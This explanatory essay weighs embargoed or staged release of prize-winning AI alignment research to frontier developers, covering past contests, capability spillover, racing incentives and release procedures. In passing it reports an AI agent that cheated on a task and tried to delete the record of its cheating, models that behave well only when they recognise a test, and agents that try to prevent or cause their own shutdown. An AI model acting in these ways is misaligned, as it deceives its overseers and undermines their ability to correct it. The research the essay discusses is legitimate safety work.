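# Embargoed and staged release of prize-winning AI safety research to frontier developers

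## What the proposal is and how alignment prizes publish now

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems that may one day outperform the people who supervise them. In an alignment prize contest, an organiser poses a problem in this field, entrants submit work, and judges award money to the entries that meet the criteria. Organisers have run these contests since at least 2017, and winners have usually received between a few hundred dollars and $50,000.

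Such a prize can also lead to unwanted capability spillover, a gain in general AI capability from a result meant to improve safety. A technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable in general, and once the winning paper is online, anyone can use it to build a stronger system. For example, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that shut down in 2022, suggested a prize for near-perfect robustness to adversarial examples in computer vision, with no loss of average performance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites the idea in its study of alignment prizes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often invisibly to the human eye, so that a model misreads it. Robustness to such images is a safety property, but any company selling image recognition would also want it, and a training method that achieved it might well improve models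 in ways unrelated to tampering.

One response is to control who sees the winning work and when. The organiser would give it first to frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time) and to safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute). Everyone else would get it later, or never. The hope is that frontier developers would use the work to make their models safer, while fewer trailing competitors used it to catch up.

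### Embargo, staged release and restricted release

Suppose a university team wins the robustness prize with a new training method. Testing also shows that models trained this way need only half the usual data, which is a large capability spillover. A release panel then decides whether to hold the result back, who receives it and when to publish it.

The panel might choose an embargo. Under an embargo, only named organisations or people, called recipients, may see a result for a fixed period or until a stated event, and there is a commitment to publish it afterwards. For example, the panel could give the method to five frontier developers and one safety institute on 1 March and announce that the paper will appear on 1 September. It could instead commit to publishing the paper on the day all five developers report that they have trained a model with the method.

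In a staged release, the panel shares the method with wider groups or in fuller detail over time. The six recipients get the full details in March, and the public gets a page describing what the method achieves. University laboratories get the code in June. The paper comes out in September without the settings that produce the data saving, which are released a year later.

Under a restricted release, the panel sets no publication date. Approved recipients get the method and other laboratories can apply for it, but the method may never be published in a journal.

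An embargo can turn into a restricted release even if the panel didn't intend one. If one of the five developers never trains a model with the method, the event that ends the embargo never happens.

The embargo has a precedent in software security, where flaws are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw that would let attackers into a program tells its maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the finder publishes when the fix is out or when a deadline passes. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw before the maker could respond, while keeping quiet would leave users exposed to whoever finds it next. The deadline is there because a maker without one may leave the flaw unfixed. When several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinating body can send the report to all of them before anything is made public.

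An embargo on alignment work would copy that sequence of private notice, a period for action and then publication, but capability spillover has no equivalent of a patch. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the patch, because there is much less left to attack. The training method in the example saves just as much data on 1 September as it did on 1 March, so the embargo gives the recipients six months of exclusive access. That may still be very useful if they spend the six months making their models safer. Choosing the recipients is also harder. A software flaw can obviously be reported to the company whose product is broken, whereas every AI developer in the world could use a better training method, and a panel that picks five of them gives those five a commercial advantage.

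### Where the billion-dollar figure comes from

An embargo would be elaborate for a $5,000 essay prize. It becomes a serious question when the prize is large enough to attract people who could solve a hard problem, and people usually mention a billion dollars. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in *Important, actionable questions for the most important century* which alignment result or product would merit a prize of that size. He thought longtermist funders, who give great weight to the far future, would be excited to pay for a well-designed prize. He expected that defining the goal, guiding entrants and judging their work would take a lot of effort.

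Rethink Priorities investigated the idea in early autumn 2022 to help decide whether to start an organisation that would run such a contest. A junior researcher with no background in prizes spent about 16 hours on it and warned readers to expect mistakes. The money available to longtermist causes shrank soon afterwards. The researcher interpreted Karnofsky's billion as a placeholder signalling that the funding could grow very large, and used it as a rough upper bound for the prize. They gave a 70% range of $10 million to $2 billion for the cost of the whole project. The low end is a failed pilot with a $1 million prize and running costs of ten times as much. The high end allows for a full-sized contest that the organisers then repeat.

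Most of the calculation concerns how many hours of research the money would buy. The researcher used the Millennium Prize Problems as a baseline. These are seven mathematical problems that have carried rewards of $1 million each since 2000. An existing estimate put the work on one of them at a million hours, which gives seven million for the set. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours, which would cost about $5,700 an hour if the prize is $1 billion. If $100 million drew the same entries, the cost would fall to about $570 an hour, and the researcher would have been surprised if the larger sum made much difference to entries. On that reasoning, the prize should probably be ten to a hundred times smaller than the headline figure. All of these numbers are uncertain, and the researcher later conceded that the Millennium Prizes were a doubtful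 baseline because mathematicians work on the problems largely for the prestige.

The researcher's list of what could go wrong is more useful here. A famous prize is meant to attract capable people from outside the field, but some of them would work on hard problems about advanced AI without much understanding of the risks. The researcher worried that they might open up dangerous lines of work and that the prize would accidentally reward capabilities research. Most of the other risks on the list come with a suggested remedy, such as having a sceptic attack the question before launch. For this one the researcher wrote only, "Not sure, but this seems important to address somehow." Early release to vetted developers is one possible remedy. The idea of a giant prize is still discussed. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (2026) mentions a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment,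 though he prefers to reward smaller steps.

### How existing prizes publish

For an embargo to work, the judges have to see an entry before the public does. The first well-known alignment prize ruled that out. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment and required each entry to first appear online between 3 November and 31 December of that year, so anyone could read an entry by the time a judge did. The organisers said that they did not want general AI research, but that the alignment work they did want "may or may not" advance it as well. They accepted that work which might advance capabilities would be public too. A commenter noticed that the rule also gave people who wanted to win a reason to wait, because later entrants could build on earlier posts. Even so, *From Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano)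 reported more than 40 entries, raised the total to $15,000 for six winners and opened another round under the same rules.

ALTER, a non-profit that supports mathematical work on alignment, achieved much the same result by specifying a format. Entrants for its $50,000 prize, which closed in October 2023, emailed their work, but it had to be written as a post for the forum LessWrong or as a paper of the kind researchers put on public preprint servers.

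Other organisers have collected entries first and published afterwards. AI Alignment Awards ran two contests in 2022 and 2023. One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, and the other was on designing systems that let people shut them down. The announcement offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work and set no conditions on publication or confidentiality. AI Alignment Awards gave final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 to seven of the 118 submissions and posted the winners' full entries on its website.

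Holding those entries back would probably have benefited no one. The largest award went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems. Roughly, they imply that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown button being pressed. He also proposed a way of training agents to avoid that result, which he described as speculative. A judge called another winning proposal not particularly promising, but praised the understanding behind it. Prizes have so far mostly gone to early ideas like these, and the fact that such ideas were published openly is weak evidence about what an organiser should do with a finished method that halves the cost of training.

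The closest thing to a release panel is in the rules of SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran it from March 2024 to April 2025 with $250,000 in prizes. Entrants had to put their code and data on a public website by default, but if a submission dealt with a dangerous capability, the Center would decide case by case whether to release the dataset. To limit spillover, the entry rules also required each benchmark to clearly separate safety from capabilities, so that developers could not raise their safety score just by building a stronger model.

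The exception covers only datasets and is triggered by a dangerous capability, which suggests that the organisers were more concerned about misuse than about faster progress in general. They did not specify in the announcement who would receive a withheld dataset or for how long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest drew nearly one hundred submissions, of which eight won. The Center for AI Safety also reports that the papers, code and datasets of all eight are public, so the exception seems to have made no difference to the winners.

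Secrecy would defeat the purpose of some prizes. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in August and September 2025 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates risky AI behaviour. The organisers wanted reproducible cases of AI agents doing things that nobody had asked for, and one of their eight criteria was "viral potential". In the top entry, an agent had to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. Nine of the 295 submissions won between $250 and $1,000 each. Palisade put the dataset of submissions online and invited other researchers to try variations.

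The newest contest, WhestBench, has the strictest rule on openness and is the one whose winning entries will be working algorithms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment, opened it in May 2026 with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that uses the weights of a randomly generated neural network to estimate its average output, aiming for more accuracy than running the network on sample inputs would give with the same amount of computation. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the motivation is that a very capable system might recognise a test and behave well during it, so researchers would like to learn from its internals what it would do.

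WhestBench offers $50,000 in prizes for its first phase and $100,000 for its second, which closes on 17 October 2026 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Winners must release their code under a recognised open-source licence. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) explains that if a team declines, its prize goes to the next eligible team. Written explanations compete for a separate award. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), entrants can email these privately to the organisers or post them on the contest forum, but only a public post can also earn a community prize. Emailing an explanation keeps little secret if the code behind it wins, and AIcrowd says the organisers will publish a report classifying entrants' methods.

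Organisers who take entries privately already hold results back for a while, because judging takes time. AI Alignment Awards stopped accepting entries on 1 May 2023 and announced its winners on 13 July. During those ten weeks, an entrant who had posted nothing elsewhere had shared the work only with the organisers and judges. An embargo would lengthen this gap and let developers and safety institutes read the work during it. This would change a prize's purpose more than its mechanics. AI Alignment Awards wanted to find new researchers and draw attention to neglected problems, and ARC hopes that its contest will spur others to improve on its methods, but both aims depend on people being able to read the work.

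A web search found no AI safety prize that embargoes winning results or shows them to developers first, though one may exist whose organiser has not put its terms online. The proposal takes the idea of a very large prize from Karnofsky's question, private notice with an end date from software security, and case-by-case review from SafeBench. Developers already pay for findings under confidentiality through their own bug bounties. For example, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bars participants from disclosing even resolved flaws without the company's consent.

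## The case for telling frontier developers first

The case for telling frontier developers first is that only they can apply a new training method to the most capable models, where a failure of alignment would probably do the most damage. Publishing the method immediately would also give it to developers who want it only because it makes training cheaper. A head start would let frontier developers use the result to improve safety before everyone else can use it to improve capabilities. Each of these premises holds for only some results, and the one about the head start is the weakest.

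### Who can use the result

Very few organisations can train a frontier model. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the 2025 requirement at more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. The university team with the robustness method could test it on small models but would need a frontier developer to find out whether it works on large ones.

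That is a good reason to involve developers early when the result is a training method. It is a weaker reason when the result is a proof, which any mathematician can check, or a test that a safety institute could run on a finished model. But a company that trails today may in two years train a model as capable as today's best, and if the organiser never publishes, it will do so without the training method.

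The premise about publication depends on trailing developers gaining more from it than leading ones. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give a reason to expect this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, although they were writing about misuse of AI research, not races between companies. They argue that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can apply a finding but would not have made it themselves. A frontier developer may be above this zone, because its own researchers might have found the method anyway. A well-funded company a year behind is probably inside it. Withholding only the code wouldn't slow such a company much, because Shevlane and Dafoe expect capable groups to rebuild code from a description.

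There is some evidence that safety research also advances AI capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines a language-model architecture whose designers drew on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The author doubts that this architecture will speed up AI progress much, but became more concerned about the risk of publishing such research. A better-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped turn text predictors into commercial products. People in the field still disagree about how much the safety researchers' work sped this up.

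The robustness method also doesn't fit the premise's assumption that a developer can take the capability gain without the safety gain. A trailing developer that adopts the method to save data also gets a model that is harder to fool, so publication spreads both benefits. The worry applies much more to a result with separable parts, such as a monitoring tool that comes with an unrelated trick for faster training.

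### What a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case for early access. It describes the release of a new AI model that can find and exploit software flaws as a game with three players. An AI lab moves first and decides how long to keep the model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over a handful of flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. The defender and attacker each attempt one step a week, and their chance of success depends on which AI model each has.

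Early access is valuable because the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the study, the average waits calculated from the paper's rates add up to about seven weeks for the attacker to exploit a single flaw and about ten for the defender to ship a patch. Users then take another nine weeks to install it. If the attacker is still using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks and the patch usually comes first. Giving both sides a better model speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides and hardly at all on the level they share.

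In the game, the lab weighs the defender's welfare against a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, when the game has two flaws, the lab does best by giving the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access, which Landolt and colleagues call a pre-release. They use "embargo" for keeping the model from both attacker and defender, so their pre-release is the policy that resembles an embargo on a prize-winning result.

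They also report that a pre-release is the lab's best choice in 80–95% of random draws, depending on which pair of successive models they examine. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, read benchmark results and estimate the rates. The draws vary the rates by about as much as the five personas disagreed. The 80–95% figure therefore describes how well the recommendation holds up when five personas of one language model disagree, and it doesn't account for any mistake they share. The researchers also had no public data on the cost of delay. They picked a value from the range in which the lab faces a real choice, and they warn that the length of the window depends on that value.

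This result depends on a clear division of roles, in which the defender in the game only defends. An alignment prize lacks that division, because a frontier developer that receives the robustness method can use it both to make its models safer and to get ahead of its rivals. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work.

### Why an alignment method is never finished

The game also depends on a software patch being able to finish the defender's work. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that it removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates then deliver it to users.

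A developer that trains a model with a prize-winning alignment method and finds fewer failures in testing still doesn't know whether the tests missed something, perhaps because the model recognised them. This worry is behind the Alignment Research Center's contest. Even if the method worked, the developer would have to apply it again to its next model, which may respond differently because it is more capable. There is no date on which a developer has finished applying the safety half of the research, so "until the developers have applied it" is a poor way to define the end of an embargo.

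Some results are more like a software patch than others. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces profanity, where researchers could delay publication until they had solved the problem. Delay works there because anyone can read the output and see whether the profanity has stopped. Robustness to altered images is fairly similar, since researchers can count a model's errors, although someone may later invent a new way of altering images. A method for preventing hidden goals is much less like a patch, because it is harder to check whether it has worked.

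The head start may also be shorter than scheduled. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026) in September, complained that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. An announcement that a team has won a very large prize would be much more informative than a rumour, because every competitor would learn that a solution exists.

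### The racing objection

Frontier developers are also racing to build more capable AI, and they have the chips, data and engineers to turn a more efficient training method into a stronger model within months. A leading company that halves its data needs can advance the frontier, while a trailing one only gets closer to it. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from the most capable systems should therefore worry more about spillover to the proposed recipients than to everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for work on alignment and draw resources away from safety research. A prize that speeds up the leaders could contribute to both problems.

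The recipients' incentives make this worse. Cheaper training benefits the company that uses it, while a lower risk of catastrophe mostly benefits other people. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a disaster. Each lab gets the full benefit of speeding up but considers only a third of the danger it adds. Gan starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe, an illustrative figure borrowed from another group's worked example. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no lab changes speed, the probability falls to 63%. But the labs respond by moving more of their computing power into capability research, and the probability ends up at 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

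On those numbers, most of the benefit remains. Gan's calculation leaves out capability spillover, though, and a method that also halved the data needed for training would have a smaller net benefit. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which every relevant company learns of an alignment breakthrough that takes few resources to apply, yet the systems they deploy some years later are just as risky as before. The post introduces a model that Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) turned into an interactive tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In the model, companies trade safety against performance, so when safety takes fewer resources, they may use the savings to improve performance. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without stronger policy, safety research can also put cautious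 labs further behind reckless ones.

The objection also counts against immediate publication, because frontier developers read published papers. It favours publication over an embargo only if exclusive access makes the recipients race harder, or if they behave worse when no outsiders can examine the method. Otherwise it is an argument for not telling developers at all.

One reply is that the organiser could attach conditions, requiring each recipient to use the method in its next model, report the results to a safety institute and promise not to spend the data saving on a larger model. Only the promise addresses the objection, and it is the hardest condition to enforce, because outsiders can't easily monitor a training run and engineers won't forget that a method works. Without a limit on how labs use the saving, conditions that require safety work may achieve less than they seem to. In Gan's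 model, when every lab has to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs put all the rest into capability research and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, so the conditions would have to be the same for every recipient.

Another reply is to deliver the result to all the rivals at once. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead of the others it is. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. Six months of exclusive use of one training method would give a much smaller lead than a year, but simultaneous delivery avoids even that. It also avoids making any lab feel left behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*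 (2026) had pairs of participants race each other while choosing between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that cooperation between labs can reduce hostility as well as risk.

Gan also shows that the race disappears if every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. Progress that takes 18 months in the race then takes 69, because no lab can get ahead. A prize organiser can't end the race by sharing one result, since the labs would keep the rest of their research private. Giving all the labs a single method at the same time makes them all faster without putting any of them ahead.

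The organiser could instead tell only safety institutes, which aren't racing to build more capable models and could check whether the method works before anyone else saw it. But institutes don't train frontier models, so a training method would go unused until they passed it on to developers. Telling only institutes works best for results they can use directly, such as a way of detecting deception in a model that a company has already built.

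### Christiano, Soares and Leake

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, weighed this trade-off differently and argued for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was writing about what existing models can do, especially in agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. His "wild guess" was that sharing such information does five to ten times as much good as harm. He argued that the people advancing AI fastest already have a good feel for their models, so most of what gets published informs outsiders such as policymakers.

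He also thought that speeding up AI progress now partly slows it later, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that each day of acceleration from better agents would later slow progress by half a day, and that a day is worth twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. If so, the time lost now and the time regained later roughly cancel out.

Christiano's argument also supports telling the public what a prize-winning method achieves and how reliable it is. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the method itself, because frontier developers would be among its most interested readers.

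Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, expects the right policy to change over time. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability research was not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth, which he wanted to see. But he also expected that if the field succeeded enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. Researchers would have to start working in private before they found those improvements. A result good enough to win a billion dollars might well come after that point.

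However, Soares would not necessarily send it to frontier developers. He favours a network across organisations whose members share freely and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of such work, had made no such commitment.

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, rejects both publication and early access for developers. Leake, who co-founded the alignment research group Orthogonal, argues that far more people are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than are trying to build an aligned one, so almost any insight helps the first group more. Leake says ideas should be shared privately among trusted alignment researchers or kept secret by whoever had them. In Leake's view, OpenAI would only use interpretability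 insights to move faster towards disaster.

Several readers disagreed. One reasoned that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, so even if every safety researcher switched sides, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. If silence slowed safety research by half, it would do far more harm than good. Another said that ideas are plentiful but mostly wrong, and that knowledge of which ones are right is scarce. That argument is less reassuring for a prize winner than for the average forum post, because the judges' main job is to identify an idea that works.

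### Three policies compared

A small calculation shows how much depends on a few of these judgements. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the organiser looks ahead three years and scores each policy in points, with higher scores better:

- In every month that the robustness method is public, outside researchers find faults in it and trailing developers build safer models with it. This is worth 3 points.
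- In the same month, faster progress by trailing developers costs 2 points.
- If frontier developers get at least six months alone with the method, they do safety work that they would otherwise have skipped under pressure from those competitors. This is worth 20 points in total.

Frontier developers also get the method under all three policies, so the calculation leaves out any good or harm they would do with it regardless of the policy.

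The six-month embargo scores highest, with 50 points. It gives 30 months at a net gain of 1 point per month, plus 20 points for the head start. Immediate publication gives 36 months at the same rate, for 36 points. Permanent restriction gets only the 20 points for the head start.

| Policy | Starting numbers | Head start worth 0 | Trailing developers cost 4 a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate publication | 36 | 36 | −36 |
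| Six-month embargo | 50 | 30 | −10 |
| Permanent restriction | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The racing objection is, in effect, that the head start is worth less than 20 points. If the recipients spend the six months on capabilities, it is worth nothing and immediate publication is better. The two policies tie when the head start is worth 6 points, the gain from six months of openness. The choice between the embargo and permanent restriction depends on how much harm trailing developers do. If they do 4 points of harm a month instead of 2, each month of openness makes things worse and restriction is better. An embargo is therefore the best of the three policies only if publication does more good than harm and the recipients use their time alone well enough to justify the wait.

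Leake would object that the calculation leaves out the harm frontier developers might do with the method. If that harm exceeds the good they do with it, all three policies are worse by the difference, and telling nobody could be better than any of them.

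## Deciding which winning results to hold back

Winning results differ in how much they would help trailing developers and how much outsiders would improve them. A release panel therefore has to judge each one separately, as SafeBench's organisers planned to do with dangerous datasets. Researchers have designed fuller procedures for other settings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out one for alignment research in general, and *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) sets out one for AI companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses how governments could review research if they had agreed to halt the development of superintelligence.

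### Who flags a result

The entrant usually understands a result better than anyone else, but may keep quiet about its hazards because a public paper brings citations and job offers. An entrant might also exaggerate the hazards, since work seems more important if it sounds too dangerous to publish.

In the process Wasil and colleagues describe, the research team fills in a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before a major release. A board drawn from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams then skims the abstract and exempts any paper that clearly needs no review. At the publication rates of the time, they expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review. A prize panel could skip the exemption step and read every winning entry in full, since SafeBench had only eight.

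They also advise researchers to consult the board before starting a project, since changing plans is harder once a paper exists. Scher describes a compulsory version, in which organisations doing sensitive work submit their research plans to officials, but concedes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. A prize organiser usually learns of the work only when it is submitted, so the practical substitute is an entry rule that forbids posting the work before the panel has seen it. This rule may still come too late for an entrant who has been building the method in a public code repository.

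### What the panel has to establish

Navaie starts from the presumption that alignment researchers publish their code, data and tests. To make an exception, a committee has to complete and sign a five-part template. For the robustness method that halves the data needed for training, the entries might look like this:

1. Who could misuse the result, how, and on what scale: any company that trains large models could use it to build a stronger one from the same data.
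2. How plausible the harm is and how large: several trailing developers would probably adopt the method within months.
3. Whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the harm: withholding the code would slow competitors only slightly.
4. The level of disclosure: delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering: 1 September.

If any of the template's five parts is missing, the panel has a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. But no part covers what the public would lose, and a panel could complete all five without considering the outside researchers who might have found a fault in the method. The template is also written to address misuse. A trailing company that uses a result to train its models more cheaply isn't misusing it, so the panel would have to count capability spillover as a separate harm.

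The questionnaire by Wasil and colleagues fills both gaps. It covers how a release would affect the pace of AI progress, how much it would help incautious developers, what benefits disclosure is meant to bring, and whether a narrower release could achieve them. Researchers also have to imagine that the release contributed to a catastrophe and describe how that might have happened. Finally, they consider whether they would feel pressure to move faster if a different group had released the work. An engineer at a frontier developer could probably answer that last question better than most judges, though the engineer's employer would have an interest in the answer.

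The panel will lack some of the facts it needs. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly, and that some of the most important advances in training have different benefits at small and large scales. The university team's data saving could therefore disappear or grow in a frontier model. A frontier developer could test this, but the panel would then have to show the method to a likely recipient before deciding whether to hold it back from everyone else.

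### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more general way to estimate the effect of publishing. Their Goldilocks zone applies to defenders as well as attackers, but the benefit to defenders also depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. Software flaws generally have good fixes that spread easily. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks in each building.

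"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This is mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That is a weak reason to withhold an alignment method, which is a possible fix that only a few companies would have to adopt to cover the most capable models. It may therefore be easier to spread than a software patch that millions of people have to install.

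The framework's distinction between attackers and defenders fits less well. For unintended harms, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest replacing attackers with people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of safety. A frontier developer could be on both sides at once, so asking which side gains more doesn't help the panel. It has to predict what each developer would do with the method. The framework also leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, which Shevlane and Dafoe say belong in any final decision.

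They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible when ten groups are close to the same result and each is using the others as its excuse. But a single prize panel can't make the other nine groups wait, and it gains almost nothing by holding back its own result while they publish.

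### What the panel can choose and how it keeps a record

Navaie provides four levels of disclosure. Applied to the robustness method, they would work roughly as follows:

| Level | What the panel releases |
|---|---|
| L0, public | The paper, code, data and test results |
| L1, public with redactions | The paper and results without the settings that produce the data saving, plus a logged reason for the cut |
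| L2, controlled access | The full method, but only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions |
| L3, delayed release | A notice that the method exists and why it is on hold, with the rest to follow |

An embargo combines L2 with L3. This scheme gives controlled access to replicators and red-teamers, who try to reproduce a result or break it. The case for L2 doesn't automatically extend to giving the same access to companies that would profit from the method.

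Redaction works best when the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who found a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin, left its genetic sequence out of their paper and shared the sequence with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. Readers could learn that the toxin existed without learning how to make it. A US advisory board recommended similar cuts to a paper on airborne H5N1 bird flu.

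They also propose what they call responsive release, in which the researchers time-stamp the paper and store it in an encrypted repository. If another team publishes much the same finding, the researchers release theirs, and if nobody does so within a set time, they may publish anyway. The time stamp proves who was first, which is also why Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram. The two papers would probably split the citations, but this drawback matters less to a prize winner, who already has the money. Somebody still has to decide how similar the other finding must be.

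Under Navaie's procedure, the committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert in the field. If people will use the result to justify deploying a system or setting policy, the committee must be a standing body with recorded minutes. Committee members sign a public log of the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee isn't independent enough or that the reconsideration date has passed. An objection triggers a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

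A prize would need to change some of this procedure. The lead researcher would be the winner, who has an obvious interest in the outcome and should probably give evidence without voting. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure leads to good decisions. Navaie tested a related rubric for scoring papers, and two coders agreed on 83% of 24 scores, but the test didn't cover any decision to withhold.

The public log is still an advantage over the alternatives. The board proposed by Wasil and colleagues can only advise a company's leaders, and its members may fear retaliation if they oppose a release that the leaders want. Under Scher's proposed pre-publication review, officials would check each result against a list of banned research, perhaps with automated classifiers. The precedents are American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and let the government block publication of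 sensitive patent applications. Scher leaves open which AI research to ban, and warns that powers like these could be used to suppress legitimate work. So the proposal gives a prize panel a way to enforce its decisions but little help in deciding which results to hold back.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A careful panel can still miss a large spillover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Christiano first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get a basic version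 working so people could study its failures and fix them with more ambitious methods.

Suppose this work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had won a prize in 2017. That year, a prototype for language models didn't look promising enough to scale up, so the panel would have struggled to name anyone who could exploit the method and would almost certainly have published the work. By 2019 OpenAI had finished its first RLHF project on language models, and a later version seemed ready for products. ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, launched in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

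People who watched this happen still disagreed about how much RLHF contributed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. He accepted the $10 billion figure as plausible once the critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He estimated that AI progress would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

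The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated examples and a successor trained with RLHF. It didn't settle how much RLHF itself contributed because, as commenters pointed out, the models might also have differed in their underlying data. Christiano was also judging his own work. He made a wild guess that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions.

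Another commenter pointed out that if safety researchers deserve little blame for RLHF's harm because someone else would have invented it, they deserve just as little credit for its benefits. Christiano replied that it still matters whether people do something sooner or in a different way. If a release panel discounts the spillover because competitors would soon find the method anyway, it should apply the same discount to the benefits of early publication.

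### Methods that solve only part of the problem

A result can do harm without any capability spillover. Suppose a method makes models pursue the goals their developers specify, but doesn't fix models that behave well only because they recognise they are being tested. A developer might think the problem was solved and deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

Some alignment researchers would share a method like this with only a few people. Others object that the inventor can publish the method's flaws alongside it, and that some companies will build powerful systems whether or not anyone has a plausible way to align them. Secrecy would also mean finishing the work without outside criticism. Those who favour restricted sharing reply that a list of flaws helps only if developers believe in them, and a company that considers deceptive models science fiction won't be put off by a warning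 that the method doesn't prevent them. People raised the same worry about RLHF, because it can remove visible bad behaviour without removing the cause. Christiano thought this was a weak reason to avoid the research, since companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes.

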